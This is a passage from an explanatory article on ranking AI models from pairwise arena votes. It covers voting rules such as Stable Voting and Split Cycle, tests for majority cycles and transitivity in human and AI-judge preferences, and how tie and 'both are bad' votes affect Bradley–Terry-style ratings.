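2. Otherwise, list every match of x against y in which x is undefeated, from x's largest margin to its smallest. If x lost the match, its margin is negative.
3. Go down the list. For each match, remove y and apply Stable Voting to the remaining candidates. The first x that wins without y is the winner.

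In the example, the first match on the list is A against C. Without C, the other three models form a cycle in which B has the smallest loss, so B wins instead of A. The second match is B against D, but without D, A beats both remaining models, so B does not win. The third match is B against C, and B wins without C, so B is the Stable Voting winner.

Stable Voting selects only a winner. A site could build a full ranking by repeatedly removing the winner and applying the rule to the remaining models, which here gives B, A, C, D. This ranking would also place every model above the models it defeats under Split Cycle, because each winner is undefeated among the models that remain.

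### What the extra decisiveness costs

Stability for winners is the condition that a winner must still win after a rival it beats joins the race. In the example, A would win without B and beats B, so A must win. B would win without C and beats C, so B must win too. Both win under Split Cycle, but a rule that always names one winner cannot satisfy the condition.

Ranked Pairs chooses only A. This makes C a spoiler, because B loses when C is included, even though B beats C and C does not win. Beat Path and Stable Voting choose only B, so B takes the win from A despite losing to A head-to-head.

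Stable Voting keeps a weaker form of the condition, under which a candidate with such a claim to win may lose only if another candidate has the same kind of claim. It then favours the claim with the larger margin. B's claim rests on its margin of 40 over C and A's on its margin of 20 over B, so Stable Voting chooses B. If B had beaten C by only 10, Stable Voting would have chosen A, and C would have been a spoiler for B here too.

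Ranked Pairs and Beat Path also lose positive and negative involvement, which protect candidates from perverse effects when new voters join. Suppose that the margins are instead as follows:

| Victory | Before | After four new voters |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100 | 104 |
| B over D | 80 | 84 |
| D over A | 60 | 56 |
| B over C | 30 | 26 |
| C over D | 24 | 28 |
| A over C | 2 | 6 |

At first, Beat Path chooses A. Then four more people vote, all ranking the models A, C, B, D. The strength of the strongest path from A to C falls from 30 to 26, while that of the strongest path from C to A rises from 24 to 28. Adding four voters who put A first therefore makes C the winner. Under Split Cycle, A is still undefeated.

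This failure is less worrying for an arena than for an election, since arena visitors never submit full rankings. The loss of stability matters more, because new models enter all the time.

All three rules also violate Coherent IIA, the weakened form of Arrow's condition. This follows from the proof by Ding and colleagues, because the three rules satisfy the standard axioms but sometimes reject a candidate whom Split Cycle leaves undefeated.

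Ranked Pairs and Beat Path still choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and extra support on existing ballots cannot make a winner lose. Both are independent of clones, although Ranked Pairs' independence depends on how it handles equal margins.

Holliday and Pacuit used simulated elections to estimate how much decisiveness these rules gain in return. With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Split Cycle returned multiple winners in only about 1% more elections than Beat Path. When Beat Path picked fewer winners than Split Cycle, it violated stability for winners more than half the time. For Ranked Pairs, which they could test only with six or seven candidates, the share was about 85%. These figures come from random ballots and concern only first place, so they do not show how much of a real leaderboard Split Cycle would leave undecided.

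### Simple Stable Voting

Stable Voting is hard to explain to people who have never heard of defeats. Simple Stable Voting avoids this concept by listing every match, including those in which x is defeated, and otherwise follows the same procedure. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that it would always choose an undefeated candidate as long as no two margins were equal. If so, the two rules would be equivalent, and an organiser could explain Simple Stable Voting while running Stable Voting, which is faster in practice.

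Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* that the conjecture is true for up to six candidates and false for seven or more. They proved it by hand for up to five. They suppose that the rule chooses a although b defeats a, then consider who would win without a, who would win without that winner, and so on. Each candidate in this chain must beat the next by more than b beats a. The chain eventually returns to an earlier candidate, and with at most five candidates, every way of doing so leads to a contradiction.

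For larger elections, the team used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula described an election through statements such as "this margin is larger than that one" and "this candidate wins when only these four run". It also required the Simple Stable Voting winner to be defeated. The solver proved in half a second that no such election exists with six candidates, but it found one with seven in 73 seconds. Three candidates were undefeated in that election, but Simple Stable Voting chose a fourth.

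Holliday and colleagues then extended the counterexample to every larger number of candidates by adding weak candidates that lose to all the original ones. They also found an eight-candidate election in which the only undefeated candidate defeats the Simple Stable Voting winner.

Extensive random searches had missed such elections, but they occur in many patterns of wins and losses. With seven candidates, 115 of the 456 possible patterns allow a counterexample for some ordering of the margins. The solver found more than 9.8 million counterexamples in 19 days and was still finding them at a steady rate when the team stopped. Those are a tiny fraction of the about 2 × 10²² possible elections of this size.

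If a site built a 300-model leaderboard by repeatedly removing the Simple Stable Voting winner, the guarantee would cover only the last six places, because the first 294 choices would all involve more than six models. A single failure would put a model above one that defeats it. The full version of Stable Voting avoids this by checking for defeats at each step.

The guarantee is even weaker when some matches have equal margins. If the rule treats those matches together, it can choose a defeated candidate with only five candidates. If it instead tries every way of breaking the ties, the guarantee holds for up to six.

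### The cost of computing a list

Split Cycle itself takes little computation. The number of steps in the strongest-path algorithm grows with the cube of the number of models. For 300 models, it takes 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, basic steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The program then compares each of up to 44,850 victories with the strongest path back from the loser to the winner. The same path strengths give the Beat Path ranking, so a site could publish both with little extra computation.

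Ranked Pairs is also quick to compute if every margin is different. If some are equal, the result can depend on which victory the rule processes first, and finding every possible winner becomes computationally hard. A fixed tiebreaking order avoids this problem but may favour some models arbitrarily. Equal margins are likely on a large arena, especially among pairs with few battles, because many of these pairs would have win rates of exactly 50% or 100%.

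Stable Voting may have to examine many smaller groups of the models on a leaderboard. About a million groups can be formed from 20 models, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ from 300. The rule can avoid most of this work when only one model is undefeated, because it stops there. But no one has established how hard either version is to compute in general. For a full list of several hundred models, tiers or Beat Path are safer choices.

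### How different are the rankings in practice?

In March 2026, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* compared 72 ranking methods on the same results. Twenty AI models had attempted the 30 questions in each of four mathematics benchmarks 80 times. The study ranked the models by average accuracy and measured how closely each method agreed with that ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With 20 models and no ties, a tau of 0.95 means that about five of the 190 pairs are in a different order.

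On the four benchmarks, average agreement with the reference was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods matched it exactly. Roger Davidson's version of Bradley–Terry, which allows for ties, matched the reference on all four benchmarks and on the 120 questions combined.

On the combined questions, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path came close to matching the reference. Their average agreement with all the other methods was 0.960, compared with 0.962 for Davidson's version. Minimax, which judges each model only by its worst loss, was much further from the reference, with agreement as low as 0.68 on one benchmark. Voting rules can therefore differ considerably in how closely they agree with Bradley–Terry.

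The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores questions on which two models do equally well, matched the reference on only one benchmark. The study gives an eight-question example in which more data would not remove the disagreement:

| Questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Three | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Three | Right | Right | Wrong |

A answers six questions correctly, B answers five and C answers two. A also beats B by three questions to two and C by six to two, so Split Cycle ranks A first. But B beats C by three to nothing, which is enough for Bradley–Terry to put B slightly ahead of A. Repeating this pattern over thousands of questions would give the same result.

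These data record whether each answer was right or wrong, not how people voted, and every model attempted the same questions equally often. In an arena, voters judge answers partly by taste, and some pairs of models meet far more often than others. The close agreement shows that the choice of rule can matter little when the data are complete and the models differ along a common scale, but not how often the rules would disagree in an arena.

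## Do human votes on AI models contain real majority cycles?

Split Cycle's treatment of cycles matters on a leaderboard only if the votes contain them. Published arena votes do contain cycles, but close results between similar models can create cycles by chance, and the best-documented ones depend on very small differences.

### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good, and different people compare each pair. If every pair gets an odd number of votes and nobody votes for a tie, each pair has a winner, and the three results can combine in eight equally likely ways. Six of these rank the models in order, and the other two are cycles. The votes therefore have a one in four chance of showing a cycle, even though the voters as a whole prefer no model to another. Collecting more votes doesn't lower this chance, because a larger odd number of votes still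 produces a winner in every pair, and either model is equally likely to win.

Elections with ranked ballots are less prone to chance cycles. If many voters ranked three candidates at random, a cycle would appear only about 9% of the time. This is because each ballot counts in all three pairwise contests, and a voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Arena votes lack this link because each vote covers only one pair.

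Chance cycles become more common as the number of similar models grows. With four equally good models, 62.5% of samples contain at least one cycle. With fifty, about 4,900 of the 19,600 groups of three would form cycles.

Ruling out chance takes many votes. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√n after n votes. For an observed 52% to lie 1.96 standard errors above 50%, the usual threshold for significance, n must be

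(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400.

With 2,400 votes, a true preference of 52% passes this threshold about half the time. If all three majorities in a cycle were 52%, they would all pass only about one time in eight. Confirming the whole cycle with 80% probability would require about 7,300 votes per pair, while the average pair on Arena's text leaderboard has about 102.

The leading models are often much closer than 52% to 48%. Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on 4 May 2026. The Elo formula gives the first model a 57% chance of beating the fiftieth (the paper reports 53%). Neighbouring models are about one point apart on average, which means a win rate of 50.1%. Establishing the order of two neighbours would take more than 450,000 votes, so chance cycles among these models are almost inevitable.

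The evidence for a cycle is no stronger than the evidence for its most doubtful victory. In the earlier example, A beat B by 600 to 400, B beat C by 550 to 450, and C beat A by 520 to 480. The first two results are hard to explain by chance, but if voters were evenly split between A and C, C would get at least 520 of 1,000 votes about 11% of the time. The votes therefore don't establish the cycle. When every pair has the same number of votes, the victory that Split Cycle discards is also the one with the weakest evidence.

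### Testing for transitivity

Statistical tests usually test weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then A has at least an even chance of beating C. Every majority cycle violates this condition. Strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model implies, also restricts the size of the win rates and can fail even when there is no cycle.

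Most older tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) notes that researchers have used such tests on the choices of honey bees and gray jays. If a test finds no violation, the preferences may be transitive or there may be too little data to detect one.

Toyoda reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis, the claim the test can reject, is that weak transitivity fails for at least three of the items. Rejecting it is positive evidence that the preferences form an order, possibly with ties.

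The test compares how well two sets of win rates explain the votes. The first set is unrestricted, while the second must violate weak transitivity somewhere. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first set's likelihood to the second's. A large value means that no set of win rates that violates weak transitivity fits the votes well.

For three models, one can calculate the statistic by finding the smallest change that would make the observed results violate weak transitivity. Suppose each pair has 1,000 votes, A beats B and B beats C by 600 to 400, and A beats C by 560 to 440. The smallest change is to make A and C even. Because C would then tie A, and A beats B, weak transitivity would require C to at least tie B, but C loses to B. Moving one pair to 50% adds roughly its squared margin divided by its number of votes to the statistic, which here is 120²/1,000, or 14.4.

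At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is above about 4.23, so these votes confirm the order A, B, C. If A had beaten C by only 520 to 480, the statistic would be 1.6. The majorities would still form the same order, but the test would not rule out a violation.

The critical value comes from the violation that is easiest to mistake for an order. Suppose C always beats A, and B is exactly even with both. Chance can tip B's two contests so that the votes seem to show the order C, B, A. With many votes, the probability that the statistic exceeds c in this case is

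½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c),

where χ²₁ is the square of a standard normal variable and χ²₂ is the sum of two independent squares. The weights are the chances that one or both of B's contests tip towards that order. Setting the total to 5% gives 4.23, and setting it to 1% gives 7.29.

With more than three models, the statistic is the lowest value across all groups of three. Toyoda proves that the critical value doesn't depend on the number of models, because extra groups can only lower the statistic and make rejection harder. So a single group of three nearly equal models can prevent the test from confirming an order for the whole leaderboard.

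Toyoda checked the test in simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, running each setting 2,000 times. In the hardest case, the test wrongly confirmed transitivity about 5% of the time, as intended. In a clearer violation, where one pair had a win rate of 40% and the rest 60%, it never did. When preferences were transitive, the test confirmed transitivity more often with more comparisons or stronger preferences. A rival test from 2021 was better at detecting weak preferences (win rates of 55%), but it assumes that no pair is exactly even. When two pairs were even, its error rate rose well above 5%.

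The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it can't be applied directly to Arena's data. A researcher could choose models that have all been compared with each other often and randomly drop votes until every pair had the same number, but this would waste data. The test also assumes that all comparisons are independent, which is doubtful if one person votes many times.

The test also cannot establish a cycle. If the observed majorities form one, the statistic is zero because no change is needed to produce a violation. A zero means only that the votes did not confirm transitivity. Establishing a cycle among three models chosen in advance requires each of the three victories to be significant by itself. Anyone who finds the cycle by searching thousands of groups needs a stricter threshold or, better, new votes on the three models. If the models were equally good, a cycle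 found by chance would reappear in the same direction in the new votes only one time in eight.

### The cycles in Arena's 2023 votes

The social-choice study of 20 Chatbot Arena models, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, also found some cycles among the weaker ones. It did so by applying maximal lotteries repeatedly. Each round removes the models that have a positive chance of being chosen. If one model beats all the others that remain, the round removes only that model, so a round that removes several models points to a cycle or a zero margin. One round removed three models that form a cycle:

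| Victory | Margin | Under Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B over chatglm-6b | 20 | Defeat |
| chatglm-6b over gpt4all-13b-snoozy | 2 | Discarded |
| gpt4all-13b-snoozy over RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 2 | Discarded |

The lottery gave gpt4all an 83% chance of being chosen and the other two about 8% each. But two of the three victories were by just two votes. The gpt4all model probably had few battles, since it beat llama-13b by only one vote, and llama-13b lost to all 19 other models.

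The study's published margins and Copeland scores are enough to find every cycle in the data. The top eleven models all beat the bottom nine, and there are no cycles among the top eleven. The bottom nine contain four cycles of three models and some longer ones. Every cycle includes chatglm's two-vote victory over gpt4all. If one person had voted for gpt4all instead of chatglm, that margin would have been zero and the data would have contained no cycles.

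Twenty models form 1,140 groups of three. Coin tosses would produce about 285 cycles among them, compared with the four in these votes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from classical statistics that puts such counts on a common scale, called the coefficient of consistency:

1 − (cycles of three) / (largest possible number of such cycles).

Twenty models can form at most 330 three-model cycles, so the consistency coefficient for the 2023 votes is about 0.99, setting aside two pairs with a zero margin. A perfectly consistent set of results would score 1.

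This is strong evidence that the majorities formed an almost perfect order, but the models in the 2023 data differed greatly in quality. Voters were comparing GPT-4 with small open models that could barely follow instructions. The low rate doesn't apply to a leaderboard where 50 models are within 50 points of one another.

### Newer data on several kinds of task

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) looked for cycles in a wider range of data. Their paper, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, develops a method for finding the best model while spending as little as possible on queries. The method needs a Condorcet winner, so they checked for one in seven sets of pairwise preferences, five from Arena or its predecessor and two from the research group TIGER-Lab.

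| Data | Condorcet winner | Weak transitivity | Models in a reported violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | Holds | – |
| Arena, search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | Holds | – |
| Arena, vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Fails | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Arena, text-to-image | Model A (name withheld) | Fails | Models B, D and C |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | GPT-4 | Fails | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b, gpt4all-13b-snoozy |
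| TIGER-Lab, text-to-video | StableVideoDiffusion | Fails | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2VTurbo |
| TIGER-Lab, text-to-image | PlayGroundV2.5 | Holds | – |

All seven sets have a Condorcet winner, so Split Cycle would choose a single winner in each, and cycles could affect only the lower places. However, each set leaves out some models, and a missing model might have beaten the winner. The first four sets include only models with public prices, and Arena's text set has five models.

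Weak transitivity fails in four of the seven sets, and Gharat and colleagues describe such failures as "quite common" in real preference data. But the 2023 cycle is the one the social-choice study found in the same conversations, so it adds no independent evidence. Gharat and colleagues report the observed win rates without testing whether chance could explain the failures. For the 2023 and TIGER-Lab sets, they required only one comparison per pair, and a single comparison gives a win rate of 0% or 100% unless it is a tie.

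In Arena's text-to-image set, three models form a majority cycle. B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. Every win rate among these three models and E is between 48% and 52%. Model A beat all four with at least 60%, and all four beat the three weakest models with at least 57%. Four equally good models would produce a cycle more often than not, and it would take about 9,600 votes to tell C's 51% from an even split.

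The strong condition fails in all seven sets, but chance can easily cause these failures too, even if Bradley–Terry holds. In the text-to-image set, A beat D with 63% and C with 60%, while D beat C with 52%. Since D beat C, strong transitivity requires A to do at least as well against C as against D. But C and D are nearly equal, so under Bradley–Terry A's true win rates against them should also be nearly equal, and which one comes out higher in the votes is close to a coin toss.

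Six of the seven sets also contain a model that beat another head-to-head without having a higher average win rate. In Arena's text set, for example, DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 this way. That set has no cycle, so Split Cycle would count the win as a defeat of V3, while Bradley–Terry with equal weights would rank V3 level with R1 or above it. In these data, the two methods disagree more often about such pairs than about how to resolve a cycle.

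### AI judges and StarCraft players

Many reports of cycles in AI evaluation come from tests in which an AI model, not a person, judges the answers. Pokharel and colleagues review several of these studies and conclude that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and are more frequent with weaker judges. One of the studies found more cycles when the answers were close in quality.

Such results don't show how often human majorities form cycles. In these tests, a single judge can compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, so a cycle means the judge's own preferences are inconsistent. In an arena, a majority cycle can appear even if every voter is consistent.

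Repeating the judgments helps separate a stable cycle from noise. Pokharel and colleagues did this with AI models that decided which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. They point out that consistency within one run and agreement between runs are separate properties, since a judge could return the same cycle every time or a ranking with no cycles that changes with every run. Of the three model families they tested, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed most closely between runs.

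Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat cycles as a fault to remove. They reword each prompt in several ways, have an AI judge compare the models' answers to every version, and drop the versions whose results contain too many cycles. They then fit Bradley–Terry or a related model to the remaining results. This is reasonable if the cycles are errors by the judge, but if they come from real trade-offs between the answers, the filter removes the evidence of those trade-offs. The same step would therefore be hard to justify for human votes.

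Competitive games resemble an arena even less. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) fits a flexible statistical model to professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the version that predicted best, more than 70% of groups of three players violated stochastic transitivity. Such violations are plausible because players can choose units and strategies that work well against a particular opponent. An AI model on Arena isn't told which model it is facing, so it can't adapt its answer in this way.

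Lee and Chen's 70% figure measures violations of strong transitivity, which requires every player to do at least as well against a weaker opponent as against a stronger one. It isn't a rate of cycles either, because in a large field no more than about a quarter of all groups of three can be cycles. If the three win rates in a group were independent random draws, a quarter of groups would be cycles. In two-thirds of the rest, the top player's win rate against the bottom player would not be the highest of the three, so 75% of all groups would violate strong transitivity.

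### How users and tasks can create a cycle

Real cycles need a cause that doesn't disappear as votes accumulate, and differences between users or tasks can provide one. Suppose that voters tend to rank three models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on essays and C, A, B on translations. On each kind of prompt, they choose the higher-ranked of any two models 70% of the time. The overall win rates then depend on the mix of prompts:

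| Code / essays / translations | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 54% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 62% | 62% | 46% |

The first two mixes produce a cycle that would remain however many people voted. The third doesn't, because more than half of its prompts are about code, so the code ranking decides every pair. The same pattern can arise if the three groups are kinds of users instead of tasks.

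A cycle of this kind is real, but it depends on the mix of prompts, so a site could create or remove it by changing the mix. Separate leaderboards for code, essays and translations would contain no cycle. Before interpreting a cycle in the overall votes, a researcher should check whether it also appears within each type of prompt.

Moondra and colleagues used a public release of about 140,000 battles to fit hundreds of separate Bradley–Terry rankings to votes grouped by language, task or both. They found large differences in rankings between languages, but grouping by task alone made little difference, which counts against the idea that tasks are the main source of cycles. However, Arena's ten task categories overlap, so a single prompt can count as code, mathematics and problem solving at once, and this may hide some differences between tasks.

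Other figures in the study exaggerate the disagreement. The overall ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about one vote in ten. That would also happen if everyone agreed on the ranking but most battles were between models of similar strength, and Arena tends to pair models that way. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't explain the differences between languages. They also scored each group's ranking on the same votes they used to fit it, which favours small groups because a ranking can more easily fit chance patterns in a few votes.

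The study also finds that a set of five rankings covers over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five rankings gives the winner a high enough chance. This standard is generous because the ranking used for each vote can depend on who won. With two exactly opposite rankings, one would always place the winner of a decisive vote higher, even if the votes were coin tosses.

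Moondra and colleagues didn't test for cycles, and many of their groups would have too few votes for such a test. In Italian creative writing, for example, the votes compare one model with GPT-4.1 mini and another with an experimental Nova model, but no vote compares a model from one pair with a model from the other. Bradley–Terry still ranks all four, but a cycle couldn't appear in these votes even if Italian users' preferences contained one.

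### Disagreement without cycles

Users can disagree without producing a majority cycle. If there are only two groups, and everyone in a group ranks the models the same way, the larger group wins every contest in which the two differ, so the majorities follow its ranking. A cycle requires at least three different rankings.

Votes can be free of majority cycles even when voters disagree sharply, as the two electorates from *Pluralistic Leaderboards* show. One is split 60 to 40 between opposite rankings, and the other is mixed. In both, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every contest by 60 to 40, so there are no cycles and the votes would pass a test of weak transitivity. Bradley–Terry gives the same result for both electorates, and so does Split Cycle.

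In the split electorate, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, whereas in the mixed one, many people who prefer a to b prefer d to c. A site could detect this difference by asking each visitor to judge two pairs, without collecting full rankings. It would have to repeat the comparisons on several prompts, because real visitors are less consistent than those in the example.

Haghtalab and colleagues use such repeated questions to build a list that also serves minorities. Their method first picks a few models that suit many users. It then sets aside the users who are well served and picks more models for the rest, in smaller and smaller batches.

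The method guarantees that, for any model left off a list of k, the share of users who prefer it to everything on the list is at most about 16/k. This limit is about half of all users for a list of 32 models and 100% for a list of 16 or fewer, so the guarantee places no real limit on a top-ten list. In experiments that partly used Arena data, the lists did much better than the guarantee. The Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes left out a model that too many users preferred to everything on the list.

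## What should a tie vote count for?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three collections of Arena battles and found that roughly 30–40% of the battles in each ended in a tie vote. A site has to choose how much weight to give these votes, even if the weight is zero. The choice cannot change which of two models is ahead head-to-head, because a tie vote favours neither. But it changes how large the lead appears, and with three or more models it can change the ranking.

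### Half a win each

The simplest way to count a tie vote is to give each model half a win. Newman (2022) notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that chess federations do this in the Elo system. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and another 100 people vote for a tie, the count becomes 110 to 90, and A's lead on the Elo scale falls from about 70 points to 35.

Standard software for fitting Bradley–Terry requires every battle to have a winner, so half-wins need a workaround. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, enters every vote twice. It records a win as two wins for the same model and a tie as one win for each model. The fitted scores are the same as with half-wins.

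The 100 ties halve A's lead but don't weaken the evidence that A is ahead. Among the 100 people with a preference, a 60–40 split is still two standard errors from an even one. A confidence interval can understate this evidence if its formula treats all 200 battles as coin tosses that score 0 or 1. Ties always score one half, so the results vary less than the formula assumes. The formula would give A's 55% score a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 2.5.

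### Leaving ties out

If the site drops the 100 ties, A's lead stays at 70 points. The score then describes only the people who preferred one answer, 60% of whom chose A. More easy prompts that both models answer equally well would not change the lead.

Dropping ties lets a few votes decide the result. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people vote for a tie and the other ten choose A. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A leads by about 3.5 points. If ties are dropped, A has won every remaining battle, and a Bradley–Terry fit to these two models has no finite solution. Neither result is a good summary of votes that show much indifference and a slight preference for A.

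### Giving ties their own probability

A third approach extends the Bradley–Terry formula so that it predicts ties as well as wins. Let π(A) = e^s(A) be the strength of model A, so that the ordinary formula becomes π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Rao and Kupper proposed this version in 1967:

P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + θπ(B))

P(B wins) = π(B) / (π(B) + θπ(A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

The parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold for a tie. In one interpretation, each voter perceives the difference in quality between the two answers with some random error, and votes for a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than ln θ. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong models tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third when θ is 2 and one half when θ is 3.

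Davidson's version of 1970 adds a term for ties to the denominator. In Newman's notation, it is:

P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B) + 2ν√(π(A)π(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(π(A)π(B)) / (π(A) + π(B) + 2ν√(π(A)π(B))).

Here ν is the odds of a tie between equally strong models. If ν is 1, half of their battles are ties, and if ν is 0, none are. Some papers write ν where Newman writes 2ν, so values of ν are directly comparable only between papers that use the same formula. In both versions, ties are most likely between equals and become rare as the gap in strength grows.

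The versions differ in how they relate decisive votes to the models' strengths. Under Davidson's formula, the odds that a decisive vote goes to A are π(A) to π(B), however common ties are. Under Rao and Kupper's, a higher threshold turns more close calls into ties, so the decisive votes are more lopsided than the strengths. A given split among decisive votes therefore implies a smaller gap in strength under their formula when there are many ties.

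| Treatment | A's lead at 60–40 | A's lead after 100 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 70 points | 35 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 70 points | 47 points |
| Davidson | 70 points | 70 points |
| Ties left out | 70 points | 70 points |

With θ at about 3.06 and ν at about 1.02, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas both predict 30% wins for A, 20% wins for B and 50% ties, exactly as observed. Telling which formula is better therefore takes votes on several pairs with different gaps in strength, not just one pair.

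Fitting the extra parameter takes little computation. Newman tested a faster procedure for fitting Davidson's model on 623,727 online chess games between 14,852 players. The faster procedure took 162 rounds of calculation, compared with 1,750 for Davidson's original.

### When the treatment changes the order

With more than two models, Davidson's model behaves differently from leaving ties out, although the two look the same in the table, because all pairs share one value of ν. If every pair has the same number of battles, Davidson's model ranks the models in the same order as counting ties as half-wins, though the gaps between scores differ.

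If each pair instead had its own ν, those parameters would absorb the tie rates, and the scores would depend only on decisive votes. For 50 models, that would require 1,225 tie parameters. The choice between Davidson's model and omitting ties therefore depends on whether pairs that tie more often do so because they are more closely matched or for some other reason.

Counting ties as half-wins can also give the same ranking as leaving them out. If every pair has the same share of ties and the same weight in the fit, half-wins pull every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, which shrinks the gaps but keeps the order. With equal weights, the two rankings can differ only if tie rates differ between pairs.

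*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, tested whether the treatment of ties affected its ranking. It compared Davidson, Rao–Kupper and half-win fits, using two selections of the data and two ways of handling verdicts that conflicted between presentation orders. All 12 combinations gave the same order, but none left out the genuine ties, which is the treatment most likely to change it. Huang and colleagues also use both half-wins and Davidson's model to rank AI models.

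Leaving ties out made more difference on the mathematics benchmarks in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, where Davidson's version matched the accuracy ranking more often than the fit without ties did. The ties there were informative because when two models both answer a question correctly, the tie helps each of them against rivals that got it wrong.

### What makes people vote for a tie?

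In chess, a draw against a much stronger player is an achievement, so Elo raises the weaker player's rating. If A is rated 200 points above B and K is 32, a draw moves about eight points from A to B. On an arena, two models may draw only because the prompt was easy, such as a question about the capital of France. Tang and colleagues suspected that ties are better evidence about prompts than about models, and they tested this in two ways.

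The researchers first tested how well four rating systems predicted battles: Elo, an online version of Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. They used 106,000 text battles among 55 models, 24,000 search battles among 13, and 30,000 vision battles among 17. Each system processed the battles in date order, predicting a win, a loss or a draw before receiving the result and then updating its ratings. The researchers then repeated the runs without updating the ratings after draws, though the systems still had to predict them.

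Ignoring draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and collection. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small; on the search data, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

A system predicts a draw when it gives the two models similar enough chances of winning. Tang and colleagues set this cut-off to suit the runs that included draw updates, which should have favoured those runs. They also tried skipping the same number of updates at random. That made almost no difference, so the gain from skipping draw updates did not come simply from using fewer votes. Skipping draw updates also improved the prediction of draws.

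For the second test, GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts (difficulty 0) and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones (subjectivity 0). If 35% of other battles ended in a draw, about 48% of battles with the easiest prompts would. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective prompts led to fewer draws.

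The gap between the models' ratings, by contrast, hardly affected the chance of a draw. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that a draw does not indicate that the two models are equal.

The evidence is weaker against tie models such as Davidson's, which predict almost the same pattern. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's formula gives a tie rate of 34% for models 100 points apart and about 32% for those 200 points apart. Ties can therefore be slightly more common between equal models even though a single tie is very little evidence of how far apart two models are.

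### Does better prediction settle the matter?

The prediction results apply most directly to systems that update after each battle. In these systems, every draw moves two ratings, and if the draw came from an easy prompt, the move is mostly noise. Arena fits all its votes together, so one odd result has little effect on the scores. Tang and colleagues did not test such a fit or compare omitting draws with the Davidson or Rao–Kupper models. TrueSkill, which has a built-in threshold for draws, gained the least from ignoring them. This hints that modelling draws may remove part of the problem, but Glicko-2 has no such threshold and gained hardly more.

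Even a large gain in accuracy would not settle what the leaderboard should measure. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, with another 900 ties. The 60–40 split is the relevant result for someone who wants to know which model is better when the difference matters. But a buyer deciding whether to pay extra for A needs to know that voters found B at least as good in 940 of 1,000 battles. A score that ignores ties can predict votes better and still hide what matters most to that buyer.

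The cause of the ties matters too. If A and B tied often because they happened to receive easy prompts, the ties are weak evidence of how the models compare on other work. They are evidence that people find the two models hard to tell apart if all pairs received similar prompts and A and B still tied unusually often. A site could check this by comparing tie rates among prompts of the same type and difficulty. Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems account for these properties of prompts.

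### "Both are bad"

A visitor who votes "both are bad" prefers neither answer and finds both unsatisfactory. These votes averaged 17% of battles in the log that Chen and colleagues studied, so how they are counted matters almost as much as how ordinary ties are counted. Tang and colleagues use a single category for draws and do not discuss the difference between "both are bad" votes and ordinary ties.

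Counting a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model lets the weaker model gain ground on prompts that neither model answered well. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one by 70 votes to 30, which is a lead of about 147 rating points. If 100 more voters find both answers bad, the count becomes 120 to 80 and the lead falls to about 70 points.

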